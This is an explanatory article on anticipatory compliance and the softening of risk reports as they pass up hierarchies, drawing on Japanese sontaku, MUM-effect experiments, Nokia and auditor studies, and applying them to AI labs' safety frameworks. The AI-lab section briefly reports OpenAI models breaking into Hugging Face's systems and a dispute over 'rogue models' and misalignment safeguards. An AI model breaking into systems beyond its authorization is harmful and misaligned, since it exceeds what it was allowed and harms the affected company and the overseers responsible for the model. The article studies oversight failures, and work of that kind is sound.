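# Anticipatory compliance and upward distortion of risk information in organizations and AI labs

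## How risk information changes on its way to decision-makers

Upward distortion is the loss or softening of information as it passes from subordinates to superiors. Anticipatory compliance is acting or judging as one believes a superior wishes, without being told to. The two often occur together. An engineer who thinks the director wants the product to be ready may describe a fault more mildly to him than she would to a colleague, so the director makes his decision believing the fault is less serious than she thinks it is. Political scientists, psychologists, economists and management researchers have studied this pattern, mostly in companies and government offices. It also matters for AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable AI models, because they rely largely on their own staff to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

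Anticipatory compliance and upward distortion can each occur without the other. A manager who condenses forty pages into one loses information regardless of what anyone wants. A clerk who guesses that his boss would like a file approved, approves it, and reports exactly what he did has complied in anticipation but distorted nothing. An investigator therefore can't tell from a softened report alone why it was softened.

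### Friedrich's rule and sontaku

Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, formulated the rule of anticipated reactions in the 1930s and later gave influence and the rule a chapter in *Man and His Government* (1963). One of his examples was a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official. Asked in private how far public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one occasion, a quarrel over Venezuela, when it had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought that counting such reversals was the wrong way to measure influence. Officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves, and they avoided the ones that would have got them into trouble, so they had no need to reverse them later.

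The rule implies that a person or group that has made officials reverse even one decision probably influences many decisions that are never reversed. In a workplace, a leader who has once overruled a cautious assessment in front of the staff may never need to do so again, because the staff will anticipate the same reaction.

Anticipating what a superior wants is not misconduct in itself, and any office depends on it. Carlson (2020), a study of recent Japanese scandals, summarizes Friedrich's later account of administrative responsibility. In that account, when A answers to B, B leaves A some discretion to do what the situation requires; B may give orders, or A may work out what B would want. For example, a good assistant books the early train because she knows her boss hates to be late. The trouble starts when A anticipates B's preferred answer to a question of fact, such as whether the train's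 brakes work, because B's preference is not evidence about the brakes.

The Japanese word for this practice is *sontaku*. Matsuura (2023), in *Japanese Politics and "Sontaku"*, translates it as anticipatory compliance and equates it with Friedrich's concept; Reuters' *Japan's "sontaku" clouds where the buck stops in school scandal* (2018) translates it as "following unspoken orders". The word became famous in 2017 because of a land sale. Moritomo Gakuen, a private school operator in Osaka, had bought a state-owned plot appraised at 956 million yen for 134 million. The Finance Ministry's local bureau had agreed to the reduction after industrial waste was found on the site. Reporters then found that the school's website named the wife of the prime minister, Shinzō Abe, as honorary principal of the planned school. Abe denied any part in the sale and promised to resign if he had been directly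 involved. The head of the school operator told foreign correspondents that he did not think Abe had intervened directly, but that he believed ministry officials had read between the lines.

Carlson points out that there was no conclusive evidence that Abe had given instructions, and that sontaku does not require any. He adds that officials had reason to guess carefully at what Abe wanted, because since 2014 a new personnel bureau had let the prime minister and his chief cabinet secretary oversee the appointments of hundreds of top bureaucrats. But Carlson is wary of how critics used the word. Abe had to prove that he had never said anything, and the more he denied it, the more he seemed to have something to hide. Because the charge doesn't depend on an instruction, it is easy to make and very hard to refute, so anyone who wants to use the idea seriously needs some way of telling when it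 is false. Matsuura adds that actors anticipate one another in several directions at once, so the prime minister is himself guessing at the wishes of parties, bureaucrats, the media and voters.

### Four places where a report can change

Suppose a shop owner has told everybody that she wants to open on the first of June. An electrician tests the old wiring and gets a reading close to the limit. Without an opening date to meet, he would have measured again. Instead, he decides that his meter runs a little high and passes the wiring. The date has changed his judgment, and he believes what he reports. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so that it favours a conclusion one has a reason to want, usually without noticing.

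A plasterer is sure that the back wall is too damp to paint and that the paint will peel by autumn. Her note to the foreman mentions only "some residual moisture, worth keeping an eye on". Each word is true, but the note leaves the foreman knowing less than she does.

Risk information can change because people choose which parts to pass on. Suppose a foreman learns that the fire doors will come a week late. When the owner rings that evening about paint colours, he doesn't mention the delay. Withholding a concern or fact that one could have raised is usually called employee silence. A closely related concept is the MUM effect, the tendency to pass on bad news less readily or less fully than good news.

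Summarizing at each level also removes risk information. The foreman's twenty lines become four in the project manager's weekly email, and the owner's husband, who reads the email, tells her that things are on track apart from a few snags. The losses compound even if nobody softens anything on purpose. If each of three people passes on four out of every five caveats, only about half reach the owner.

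Distinguishing these matters because they leave different evidence. Softened wording often leaves earlier drafts behind. If the foreman stays silent, the supplier's message is still on his phone, and anyone can compare a summary with its source. But if the electrician's judgment is biased, no better version ever existed, on paper or in his head. Asking him to be frank will not help, because he already is. The owner would have to send in a second electrician who has not heard about the first of June.

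### Rival explanations and how to test them

When a report makes a risk look smaller than it later proved to be, anticipatory compliance is one possible explanation, but there are at least four others. The author may have honestly disagreed with those who saw more danger. Someone may have explicitly pressured the author with an order or a threat. The report may have left out detail because it had to be short. Or the cause may be normalization of deviance, a term best known from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle. It means that people gradually come to accept warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no harm. This differs from anticipatory compliance because everyone's standards have slipped, including the leader's, and nobody is guessing what anyone else wants.

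To separate them, it helps to ask whether the author knew what the leader wanted, whether anyone gave an instruction, and whether the report would have differed if the leader had wanted something else.

| Explanation | Leader's wish known? | Instruction given? | Different report otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory compliance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Honest disagreement | Perhaps | No | No |
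| Explicit pressure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary summarizing | Perhaps | No | No |
| Normalization of deviance | Perhaps | No | No |

The main question, and the hardest to answer, is whether the report would have differed if its writers had not considered the leader's view. That didn't happen, so it can't be observed, but some evidence can help. The same people may have written differently about the same matter to another reader, or assessors who did not know the leader's view may have reached a different result. The kind of information omitted also matters. A summary that is merely short should leave out both good and bad news, so lack of space is a poor explanation if it keeps every achievement and drops the caveats.

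Real cases will often be mixed. An open reprimand one year can produce silent compliance the next, roughly as Friedrich's rule predicts. A standard may also slip faster where people know the leader would like it to.

The Moritomo sale is the best-known example of sontaku, and a plausible one. Officials could easily have guessed at a wish from the name on the website, and nobody has produced conclusive evidence of an instruction. But the case does not pass the last test, because the evidence Carlson gathers does not settle whether another buyer would have got the same price. The waste was an ordinary reason for some reduction, and the officials involved had discarded key documents, as the record-keeping rules then allowed. The Finance Ministry also altered public documents, but a cover-up afterwards does not establish why the officials agreed to the price.

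### What silence is worth

How much a leader learns from hearing of no problem depends on how readily her staff speak up. Suppose that 20% of projects, or 200 out of 1,000, have a serious problem and that staff never raise a false alarm.

If staff report 90% of the real problems, the leader hears about 180 of them. She hears nothing about the other 20, and nothing about the 800 sound projects. Of the 820 projects on which everyone is silent, 20 are in trouble, which is 2.4%. If staff report only 30% of the real problems, they raise 60 and keep quiet about 140. Now 140 of the 940 silent projects are in trouble, or about 15%. In general, with a prior chance *p* of a problem and a reporting rate *r*,

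P(problem | silence) = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

When no one reports a risk on a project, the leader sees no difference between the two organizations. If she assumes a reporting rate of 90% when the true rate is 30%, she underestimates the danger about sixfold.

Senior managers seem prone to misjudging the feedback they get from staff. For *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, Tourish and Robson surveyed 146 staff at a European health care organization and held interviews and focus groups. Informal feedback to senior managers was mostly absent, and what there was tended to be inaccurately positive. The managers overestimated how much they received and were unwilling to consider that it might be distorted. The study covered a single organization during a reorganization, so it doesn't show how common this misjudgment is. In a companion paper, *Sensemaking and the distortion of critical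 upward communication in organizations*, Tourish and Robson found that managers also disregard much of the already muted criticism that reaches them, which has the same effect as not receiving it.

The calculation ignores false alarms and assumes that only one person knows of the problem. Including false alarms changes little. If staff also raise an alarm about 10% of the sound projects, the two results become 2.7% and about 16%. The number of witnesses can matter much more. If five people know of the problem and each has an independent 30% chance of reporting it, silence from all five lowers the chance of a problem to 4%. But if they all keep quiet for the same reason, because they know what the leader wants, four of the five silences add no information and the chance stays at 15%.

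### From tests to launch at an AI lab

A safety framework is an AI developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when they appear. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The details differ between companies, but risk information takes much the same route to decision-makers.

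The process begins with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. One threshold in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. In the capability assessment, staff test the model and judge from the results whether it has reached the threshold. The launch decision, that the system is safe enough to release or put to use, rests on this assessment and on the state of the safeguards. If a harmful or unauthorized event occurs, staff describe it in an incident report for managers, authorities or the public, and what they have learned can reopen the assessment.

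At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the scaling policy, then approve the report and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards and receive the report and the colleagues' comments. They need to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

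Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff track three areas of dangerous capability, including biology and chemistry. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, and management makes the final decision. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then wrote in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* that it would take its finished review of the incident to the advisory group and to its Safety and Security Committee.

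These rules are changing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI announced a new version of the framework in August, after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI insisted that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. In both companies' written procedures, however, the people who assess a model work for the people who decide whether to launch it.

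### Where discretion remains

Staff can follow every step of such a procedure and still have much to decide for themselves. According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, the economist Gordon Tullock argued that employees have most to gain from carrying out their supervisors' wishes where nobody can measure performance clearly. He was writing about government bureaus. AI companies can measure some performance by prices and profits, but they cannot judge from sales figures whether their safety assessors were right.

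The effort spent on testing is one such matter, because testers may find an ability only if they work to draw it out. They can let the model try a task many times and keep the best attempt, or have it reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that a review of the policy's first year found that some tests had lacked basic techniques of this sort. The company counted this as a lapse but thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. In its current policy it promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but someone still has to decide how much effort is significant.

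Testers must also turn a threshold into questions that a person or a test can answer, and they have some choice in how to word them. In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic described its threshold for automated AI research as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean that the pace of AI progress had doubled or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress, and noted in the policy that doubling the inputs to research need not double its output. Before that clarification, two assessors could have asked their colleagues different questions and received different answers, while both believed they had asked about the threshold.

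Results can be ambiguous too. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The rules may need just as much interpretation. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the High risk level for cyberattacks. Outside experts held that the framework called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that these applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. In practice, the company's interpretation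 governed the launch.

The severity assigned to a report determines how soon Anthropic's board hears about it. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and they can choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company has committed to notifying the board promptly if it finds a report both substantiated and material to safety. Other reports reach the board in a quarterly update, so if someone judges that a breach was not material, the directors may not hear about it for up to three months.

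## Experiments and surveys on withholding bad news from superiors

Experimenters can test directly for the MUM effect, the reluctance to pass on bad news, because they can vary whether the news is good or bad and keep everything else the same. The social psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser did this in 1970 and named the effect after "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Their participants were not reporting to a boss, so other researchers studied what happens when the recipient controls the sender's career, mostly through surveys and interviews.

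### The message for Glenn Lester

Rosen and Tesser told participants that they would be comparing deodorants. While a participant worked, an experimenter came in and announced that Glenn Lester, who was not there, should call home immediately. Some participants heard that there was very good news for him, and others that there was very bad news. The experimenters then left, supposedly to look for Lester, and a little later an actor playing him walked in.

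Head, Griffin and Bateman (1984), in *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News*, recount that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester he had a message. In the good-news group, 82% also told him the news was good, but only 26% of the bad-news group told him it was bad, even though he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. *The MUM Effect*, a summary by the consultancy The Decision Lab, adds that nine participants in the good-news group gave him the full message as soon as he walked in, compared with two in the bad-news group. Afterwards, the two groups reported feeling equally responsible for passing on the message and said they were confident they had understood it, so neither confusion nor a weaker sense of duty explains the gap.

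Almost everyone passed on the message, but most of those with bad news left out the part that made it bad. Someone checking only whether Lester had received his message would have found nearly perfect compliance. The same could happen in an office that checks whether staff have filed a report but never compares the report with what they knew.

Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to exclude any history or working relationship between the two people, any stake in the message, and any obvious reward or punishment. The reluctance can therefore occur without a hierarchy, but the experiment can't show how much a hierarchy adds to it.

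In 1972 Tesser, Rosen and Conlee tested whether people's willingness to pass on news depends on who receives it. A participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting good or bad news. Both actors left, an experimenter gave the participant the message, and then one actor came back. When the uninvolved actor returned, 85% of participants told him about the message and whether the news was good or bad. When the actor expecting the news returned, all participants passed on good news, but only half passed on bad news. In an office, this would mean that colleagues know about a fault well before the manager whose plans it upsets.

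People can also be more reluctant to pass on bad news when it is important. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and in Madrid they made no such distinction.

Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, estimated the typical MUM effect as a correlation of .30 to .40, which psychologists consider medium-sized. This is roughly equivalent to 67 people in 100 passing on good news and 33 in 100 passing on bad news. The difference in the Glenn Lester experiment was larger, but that experiment was small.

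Such a gap could arise because people dislike giving bad news or because they are eager to give good news, and Rosen and Tesser's design could not distinguish between the two. Dibble therefore added neutral news in his third study, in which 114 participants told a stranger that she had scored high, average or low on a test. Their reluctance and the delay before they spoke both rose steadily as the score fell. According to The Decision Lab, Dibble and his colleague Timothy Levine concluded in 2010 that both motives contributed. A manager may therefore hear good news early as well as bad news late, which can make a project look healthier than it is even before anyone has withheld bad news for long.

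### Protecting oneself or sparing the recipient

People might withhold bad news because they fear the recipient will think badly of them, or because they don't want to upset the recipient. A manager who wants to hear more bad news could address the first concern with an anonymous channel, which protects the sender's reputation. That does little for someone who is worried about upsetting her, who may only need to be told that she would rather know.

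In 1987, Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested whether people hesitate to give bad news out of sympathy or as a display for the recipient. Participants had to tell a test-taker, who was really an actor, that she had done very well or had failed on what they thought was an intelligence test. Some participants believed that she could see them and others that she could not. Bond and Anderson reasoned that if sympathy caused the hesitation, it should occur whether or not she was watching. Participants were slow only when they had to announce a failure and believed she could see them. The other three groups did not differ significantly from one another, so the hesitation looked like a display for the recipient.

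Dibble objected that all the participants were strangers to the test-taker, and people have less reason to care about a stranger's feelings than a friend's. Dibble also argued that people are less likely to share each other's distress when they can't see each other, so removing the audience may also have reduced the participants' sympathy.

For his first study, Dibble recruited 165 pairs of women, some of them close friends and others strangers who had just met. One woman in each pair judged from photographs whether two people were lovers, friends or strangers, and her partner told her the score. Dibble had secretly replaced the answer sheet with one showing 30% or 85%. The women with bad news took longer to speak, but they took about as long with friends as with strangers. Concern for the recipient should have made them slower with friends, and concern for their own image should have made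 them slower with strangers, so the result fits neither simple prediction. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) nevertheless describes the data as more consistent with self-presentation, the concern for one's own image.

Dibble also coded what the women said. They raised doubts about the test's validity only when the score was low, which looks like motivated reasoning. A reader can't detect this from the reports of low scores alone and would have to check whether the same people doubted the test when the results were welcome.

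*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) weakened the evidence for self-protection. It asked 360 students to imagine that they had glimpsed the exam score of a close friend who needed 75% to graduate on time. The friend had either passed or failed, and now asked them in person, by text or by email whether they knew the result. Dibble analysed the 309 students who correctly remembered which channel the friend had used. Their average reluctance on a seven-point scale was 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed, and the channel made no difference.

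He then looked at which fears predicted reluctance. When a student's fear of distressing the friend was one standard deviation higher, her reluctance was 0.79 standard deviations higher, with the other fears held constant. The figure for fear of being blamed was 0.12, and fear of being thought badly of did not predict reluctance.

The students had nothing to lose in this scenario, because they had not caused the friend's failure and the friend had no power over them. An engineer who reports a fault may have caused it and may be reporting it to the manager who sets her salary. Reluctance is also different from silence. Whether the news was good or bad accounted for about half of the variation in how reluctant the students felt, but only about a tenth of the variation in how likely they thought they were to tell. Dibble acknowledged that the study did not measure what students did with a real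 friend.

### Giving bad news to the boss

A difference in rank alone doesn't stop people from passing on bad news. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers, who had to tell the supervisors below them whether the company had approved their budget requests. The researchers expected the managers to put refusals in a memo and keep their distance. Instead, the managers chose to deliver bad news face to face significantly more often than by telephone or memo, at least when it concerned their subordinates' pay raises. Head and colleagues also cite a 1979 experiment by Cynthia Fisher, in which superiors gave subordinates feedback faster after poor performance than after good performance.

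In the budget experiment, however, the experimenter explicitly told the managers to pass the bad news down the hierarchy. Such a duty makes it hard to say nothing, but it doesn't determine how frankly a subordinate will write about a fault to her superior. She also has more to lose than a manager giving bad news to subordinates.

Read (1962), an early study of upward reporting, linked the accuracy of subordinates' reports to their ambition and their trust in their superior. Ambitious subordinates have a reason to hide their difficulties from the person who decides on their promotion, and they have another if they don't trust that person. According to *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015), Athanassiades (1973) and Roberts and O'Reilly (1974) tied distortion both to personal traits, such as trust and the drive to get ahead, and to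 the structure of authority. Their results suggested that people are particularly reluctant to give superiors negative information. O'Reilly (1978) again found that distrust was associated with suppressing information, especially information that made the sender look bad.

The Decision Lab describes a larger survey, published in 1986, in which Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani questioned more than 300 clerical and managerial employees at eight ranks of a public utility. They asked about four practices: passing on only some of the information received, stressing some parts of a message and shortening others, withholding useful information, and changing it. Employees who trusted their supervisors and found them supportive reported less distortion, and those who were unsure what their job required reported more.

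Fulk and Mani promised anonymity, which probably made the answers franker. But the employees described both their supervisors and their own conduct, and someone who resents their supervisor may describe both negatively. Distortion could also make supervisors less supportive, if they keep discovering that reports are wrong. The survey therefore can't show that more supportive supervisors would have received more accurate reports.

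Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees about concerns they had not raised with their superiors, and why. Reitzig and Maciejovsky report that hierarchical structure was a reason for silence in 20% of the cases Milliken and colleagues collected. Interviews suit this subject because a concern that nobody raised usually leaves no record, so the person who withheld it is often the only witness. But 40 interviews can't establish how common such silence is or whether the employees identified its true cause. Reitzig and Maciejovsky similarly object that the effect of hierarchy in such studies may be confounded with other explanations.

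### Beliefs that nobody tests

Many employees have rules about speaking up that they have never tested with their current boss. Detert and Edmondson (2011) called these rules implicit voice theories. Examples include not embarrassing the boss in front of others and not raising a problem without solid data or a solution. Employees may have learned them in an earlier job, at school or from a colleague's story.

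These beliefs explain how a leader who punishes nobody can still have silent staff. Suppose that Maria, a tester, thinks there is a 40% chance that her director will hold an objection against her. She would count that as a loss of 10, and being heard as a gain of 4. Speaking up then has an expected value of

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6,

so she says nothing. The true chance that he would hold it against her may be zero. But she could learn this only by objecting, or by watching someone else object, and her colleagues are making the same calculation. A year later she still believes 40%. She may even have become more certain, because she has never heard anyone contradict the director and takes this as a sign that it is dangerous.

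The director has no reason to correct Maria's belief, because he doesn't know she holds it and the silence looks to him like agreement. She has heard directors say their door is always open without meaning it, so he would do better to let the staff see him thank someone for an objection that left him worse off. That would give everyone evidence they could otherwise get only by taking a risk.

Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions began with a leader who had reversed at least one decision. Staff with implicit voice theories may withhold bad news even if no leader has reversed them, or if only a different leader has. This complicates any investigation of a softened report, because evidence that the leader sincerely wanted bad news does not show that her staff thought so. An investigator has to find out what they believed when they wrote the report.

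The argument explains how silence can last, but it doesn't establish that false beliefs cause most of it. Some employees are right to fear how their bosses would react. An outsider can't tell whether a silent team's fear is justified without learning what happened to the people who did speak up.

### What middle managers pass up

In 1986, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz gave a reason to expect subordinates to pass on more in a taller hierarchy. Suppose a manager recognizes four out of five good ideas. If she decides alone, 80% of the good ideas survive. If a second manager with the same ability must also approve them, only 64% do. Sah and Stiglitz argued that the lower manager will compensate by passing on ideas she is unsure about, because her superior will check them. The more superiors there are above her, the less strict she should be.

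Organizational psychologists expect subordinates to withhold information from their superiors for two reasons. A subordinate may fear criticism if the information turns out to be worthless (evaluation apprehension), and she may feel that she has no influence on what happens afterwards (lack of control). Each further layer of hierarchy reduces the flow of information more, because her direct superior has the same worries and will also forward less.

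Reitzig and Maciejovsky tested these predictions at a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees. In 2006 the company invited its staff to submit ideas for improving products and processes. Middle managers judged whether each idea was useful for their local business, the company as a whole, both or neither. They and their colleagues handled the local ideas, but ideas that might be useful company-wide went to their superiors. The employees did not know who had evaluated their ideas, so the managers did not need to worry about offending them.

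The analysis covered 9,765 assessments and 110 managers. After controlling for the idea's category, length and wording, and for characteristics of the manager and submitter, Reitzig and Maciejovsky found that managers in more hierarchical divisions passed fewer ideas up. Each additional manager at a division's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10% fewer ideas passed up. When the same managers judged whether an idea was useful locally, where no superior would check their decision, hierarchy had no visible effect. This contrast is the best reason to think that superiors affected how many ideas managers passed up.

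Reitzig and Maciejovsky measured hierarchy by division, but the company had only three main product divisions. Other differences between the divisions might explain part of the result, no matter how many ideas the managers read. The quality of the ideas is also uncertain, because length and the number of positive and negative words are crude measures of it. Without a second assessment of the rejected ideas, nobody can say how many good ones the company lost.

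Reitzig and Maciejovsky also considered and rejected the explanation that managers had gradually learned what their superiors liked and adjusted to it. The field study is therefore evidence of upward distortion in a broad sense, but it gives little support to anticipatory compliance.

Reitzig and Maciejovsky ran an experiment with 60 students to separate the effects of fear from those of lack of control. In each round, a student received ten ideas of uncertain quality and enough play money to learn the exact quality of six. The student then chose which ideas to send to a simulated superior, who in some rounds also had a superior. Everyone earned more when the organization avoided missing good ideas or adopting bad ones. After 20 rounds, one group continued under the same rules. Students in a second group were fined 400 units for sending a bad idea, to represent evaluation apprehension. Those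 in a third group paid 200 units for every idea they sent, good or bad, to represent lack of control.

| Group | Change in ideas passed up, out of ten, when a second superior is added |
|---|---|
| No extra cost | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Fine for each bad idea | −0.1 |
| Charge for every idea | −2.0 |

The last two figures combine the effect of the extra superior in the first group with the additional effect in the other groups. Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that lack of control matters far more than fear of criticism.

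That conclusion depends heavily on what the students were charged for. A student could avoid most fines by checking ideas carefully, but she could avoid the charge only by sending fewer ideas up. Losing play money is also a mild substitute for facing an angry boss, and a processing fee is a mild substitute for feeling that nobody will listen. The experiment does show convincingly that small, routine charges can greatly reduce the flow of information even when nobody is afraid and everyone wants the organization to succeed. For an AI lab, this would mean that requiring a form, a meeting and two rounds of questions for every concern might suppress more concerns than a bad-tempered director does.

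Reitzig and Maciejovsky studied only ideas, not warnings. The economists' argument should apply at least as well to warnings, since a superior can check and dismiss a doubtful one, while a warning that stops halfway up protects nobody. In an earlier pilot study, engineering and science students passed more ideas up when there were more superiors, as economists predict, but they stopped doing so once passing ideas up had a cost.

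### Nokia's phone software

Timo Vuori and Quy Huy interviewed managers and engineers at Nokia, which once dominated the mobile phone market, to find out why it lost the competition over smartphones. In their account, published in 2016, middle managers knew that the phone software was falling behind its rivals and that the schedules were unrealistic, but they kept quiet or gave optimistic reports because they were afraid of how top managers would react. Top managers, who were afraid of competitors and investors, pressed for faster delivery and believed that the software was in better shape than it was.

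The case falls between two of the explanations for a softened report. Top managers openly pressed their subordinates to deliver sooner, but that was not an order to misreport progress. The subordinates inferred that an honest schedule would be unwelcome.

Vuori and Huy interviewed people who already knew the outcome. Someone who had vague doubts about the software at the time may remember them as firm knowledge, and may attribute his silence to fear because that is easier to admit than having failed to see the problem. Top managers also have a reason to say that nobody told them. The two levels agree that bad news did not travel up, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because this account excuses both of them.

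Documents from the time would be better evidence. If a progress report left out serious faults recorded in the same month's test results, hindsight could not explain the omission. An investigator would still need to find out why the report left them out, and interviews could help.

The harm caused by the silence is harder to establish. If top managers had heard the truth earlier, they might have replaced the software or changed the schedule. They might also have carried on as before, or made the right decision and still lost to Apple and Google.

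## Auditors who know their superior's view, and the economics of the yes man

Nokia's middle managers said they had known that their software was in worse shape than they reported. A subordinate can also mislead his superior without withholding anything, if her opinion has already changed his. Auditors are a good group in which to study this because they judge ambiguous evidence about a company's accounts and work under a partner, a senior member of the audit firm, who often has a view of her own.

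### The partner's view, before or after the evidence

Around 2000, audit firms were moving toward real-time review, in which supervisors comment on an audit while it is under way. Staff therefore learned their supervisors' views earlier. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, tested whether this timing affects auditors' conclusions. He asked auditors to make a going-concern judgment, that is, to judge whether a company was likely to stay in business. One group learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence, and the other learned the same view afterwards.

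Wilks found that auditors who had learned the partner's view early were closer to it, both in how they interpreted individual pieces of evidence and in their final judgments.

Sensible deference doesn't explain this. A junior auditor has good reason to give some weight to the opinion of a more experienced partner, but both groups knew the partner's opinion in the end. Suppose one piece of evidence is a bank's letter offering to extend a loan. If the partner expects the company to fail, that is some reason to expect failure, but no reason to discount the letter. An auditor who plays down the letter because of the partner's opinion, and also gives weight to the opinion itself, has counted it twice.

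Psychologists call this predecisional distortion, which means bending evidence toward a conclusion before reaching it. Wilks could see how similar auditors read the same evidence before they knew what their superior thought, which brought him close to a comparison that an investigator of a real case can't make. The auditors who heard from the partner late had already committed to a reading, and some may have stuck to it to be consistent. That could explain part of the gap in the final judgments, but not the gap in how the two groups read the evidence.

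People distort evidence even when no superior is involved. Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000), in *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons*, found that auditors and salespeople choosing between two options distorted new information to favour whichever option was ahead, though the auditors did so less. Holding participants accountable for their decisions, in a way that resembled a supervisor's review, somewhat reduced the salespeople's distortion but not the auditors'.

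In the doctoral dissertation *The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion*, Kim studied auditors at the Australian and South Korean offices of one of the four largest audit firms. She found distortion only when the view they were given came from a superior. A colleague's opinion should also make auditors favor one conclusion early, so that alone is not enough to explain the partner's influence.

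Kim found less distortion in South Korea, although she had expected more because she took its culture to place more emphasis on hierarchy. Interviews suggested that the Korean auditors thought less highly of their supervisors' expertise, and a follow-up study supported this explanation. Auditors did not distort the evidence when they had reason to think the supervisor lacked expertise, and they distorted it most when the supervisor was clearly an expert. When they knew nothing about the supervisor's expertise, they leaned most toward her view if she favoured a more cautious audit. This looks more like trust than fear. Kim suggests that the distortion may do less harm than researchers had assumed and may even make audits more efficient.

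She may be right about the efficiency of a routine audit. But a partner who asks for a junior's assessment already has her own opinion, and if the junior's reading of the evidence just reflects it, she may think two people reached it separately. This is harder to notice when the junior trusts her than when the junior fears her, because a trusting junior has no misgivings to draw out.

In a second experiment, Wilks tested whether auditors foresee the effect. The auditors expected subordinates to agree with their supervisors, but did not expect more agreement when subordinates learned the supervisor's view earlier. A partner who believes the timing makes no difference will see no harm in giving her opinion on the first day of the audit.

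### Audiences with known and unknown views

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already found something similar outside auditing. In *Accountability*, he wrote that people who have to answer for their judgments are like politicians. He assumed that they generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. Agreeing is an easy way to do that when they know what those people think.

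In research Tetlock published in 1983, people who had to justify their judgments to someone whose views they knew shifted their judgments toward those views. People who didn't know their audience's views thought more carefully. *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on how managers rate their staff, cites Tetlock's work for the claim that accountability in an ambiguous situation makes people think more and can reduce their biases. A plausible reason is that people who don't know which side will object have to prepare for objections from both. An auditor who knows that the partner expects the company to fail only needs to collect reasons why it will.

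*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on accountability and found that it can weaken a bias, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on the conditions. Accountability tends to produce more careful thinking when people don't know their audience's views and must justify how they reached a judgment. A leader who merely reminds her staff that they will have to answer for their assessments may therefore make those assessments worse if the staff also know which assessment she hopes for.

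Asking people to justify their method helps because a sound method can lead to an unwelcome result. A tester who must explain which tests she ran and why can defend her finding whether or not the director likes it. If she answers only for the finding, the director's reaction matters much more to her. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments on the subject and describes the benefits of this approach, but also notes blind spots in the research. One obvious limit is that a tester can document an easy test as thoroughly as a hard one.

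Laboratory participants usually answer to one person, whereas employees often answer to several. In *Do the Right Thing*, account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was socially acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. However, people may choose what to stress in a meeting for tactical reasons, and may know which facts they have left out.

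### Paying people to be accurate

Researchers can test whether people sincerely believe a biased public report or shaded it on purpose by asking for their private judgment and paying them for accuracy. Those who shaded the report on purpose then have a financial reason to give their real view. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, used this method after first studying how professional auditors respond to a conflict of interest.

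In one experiment, 139 auditors at a Big Four firm judged five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor thinking of buying into it. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the other group. It made no difference whether they worked out their own figures before or after seeing the company's.

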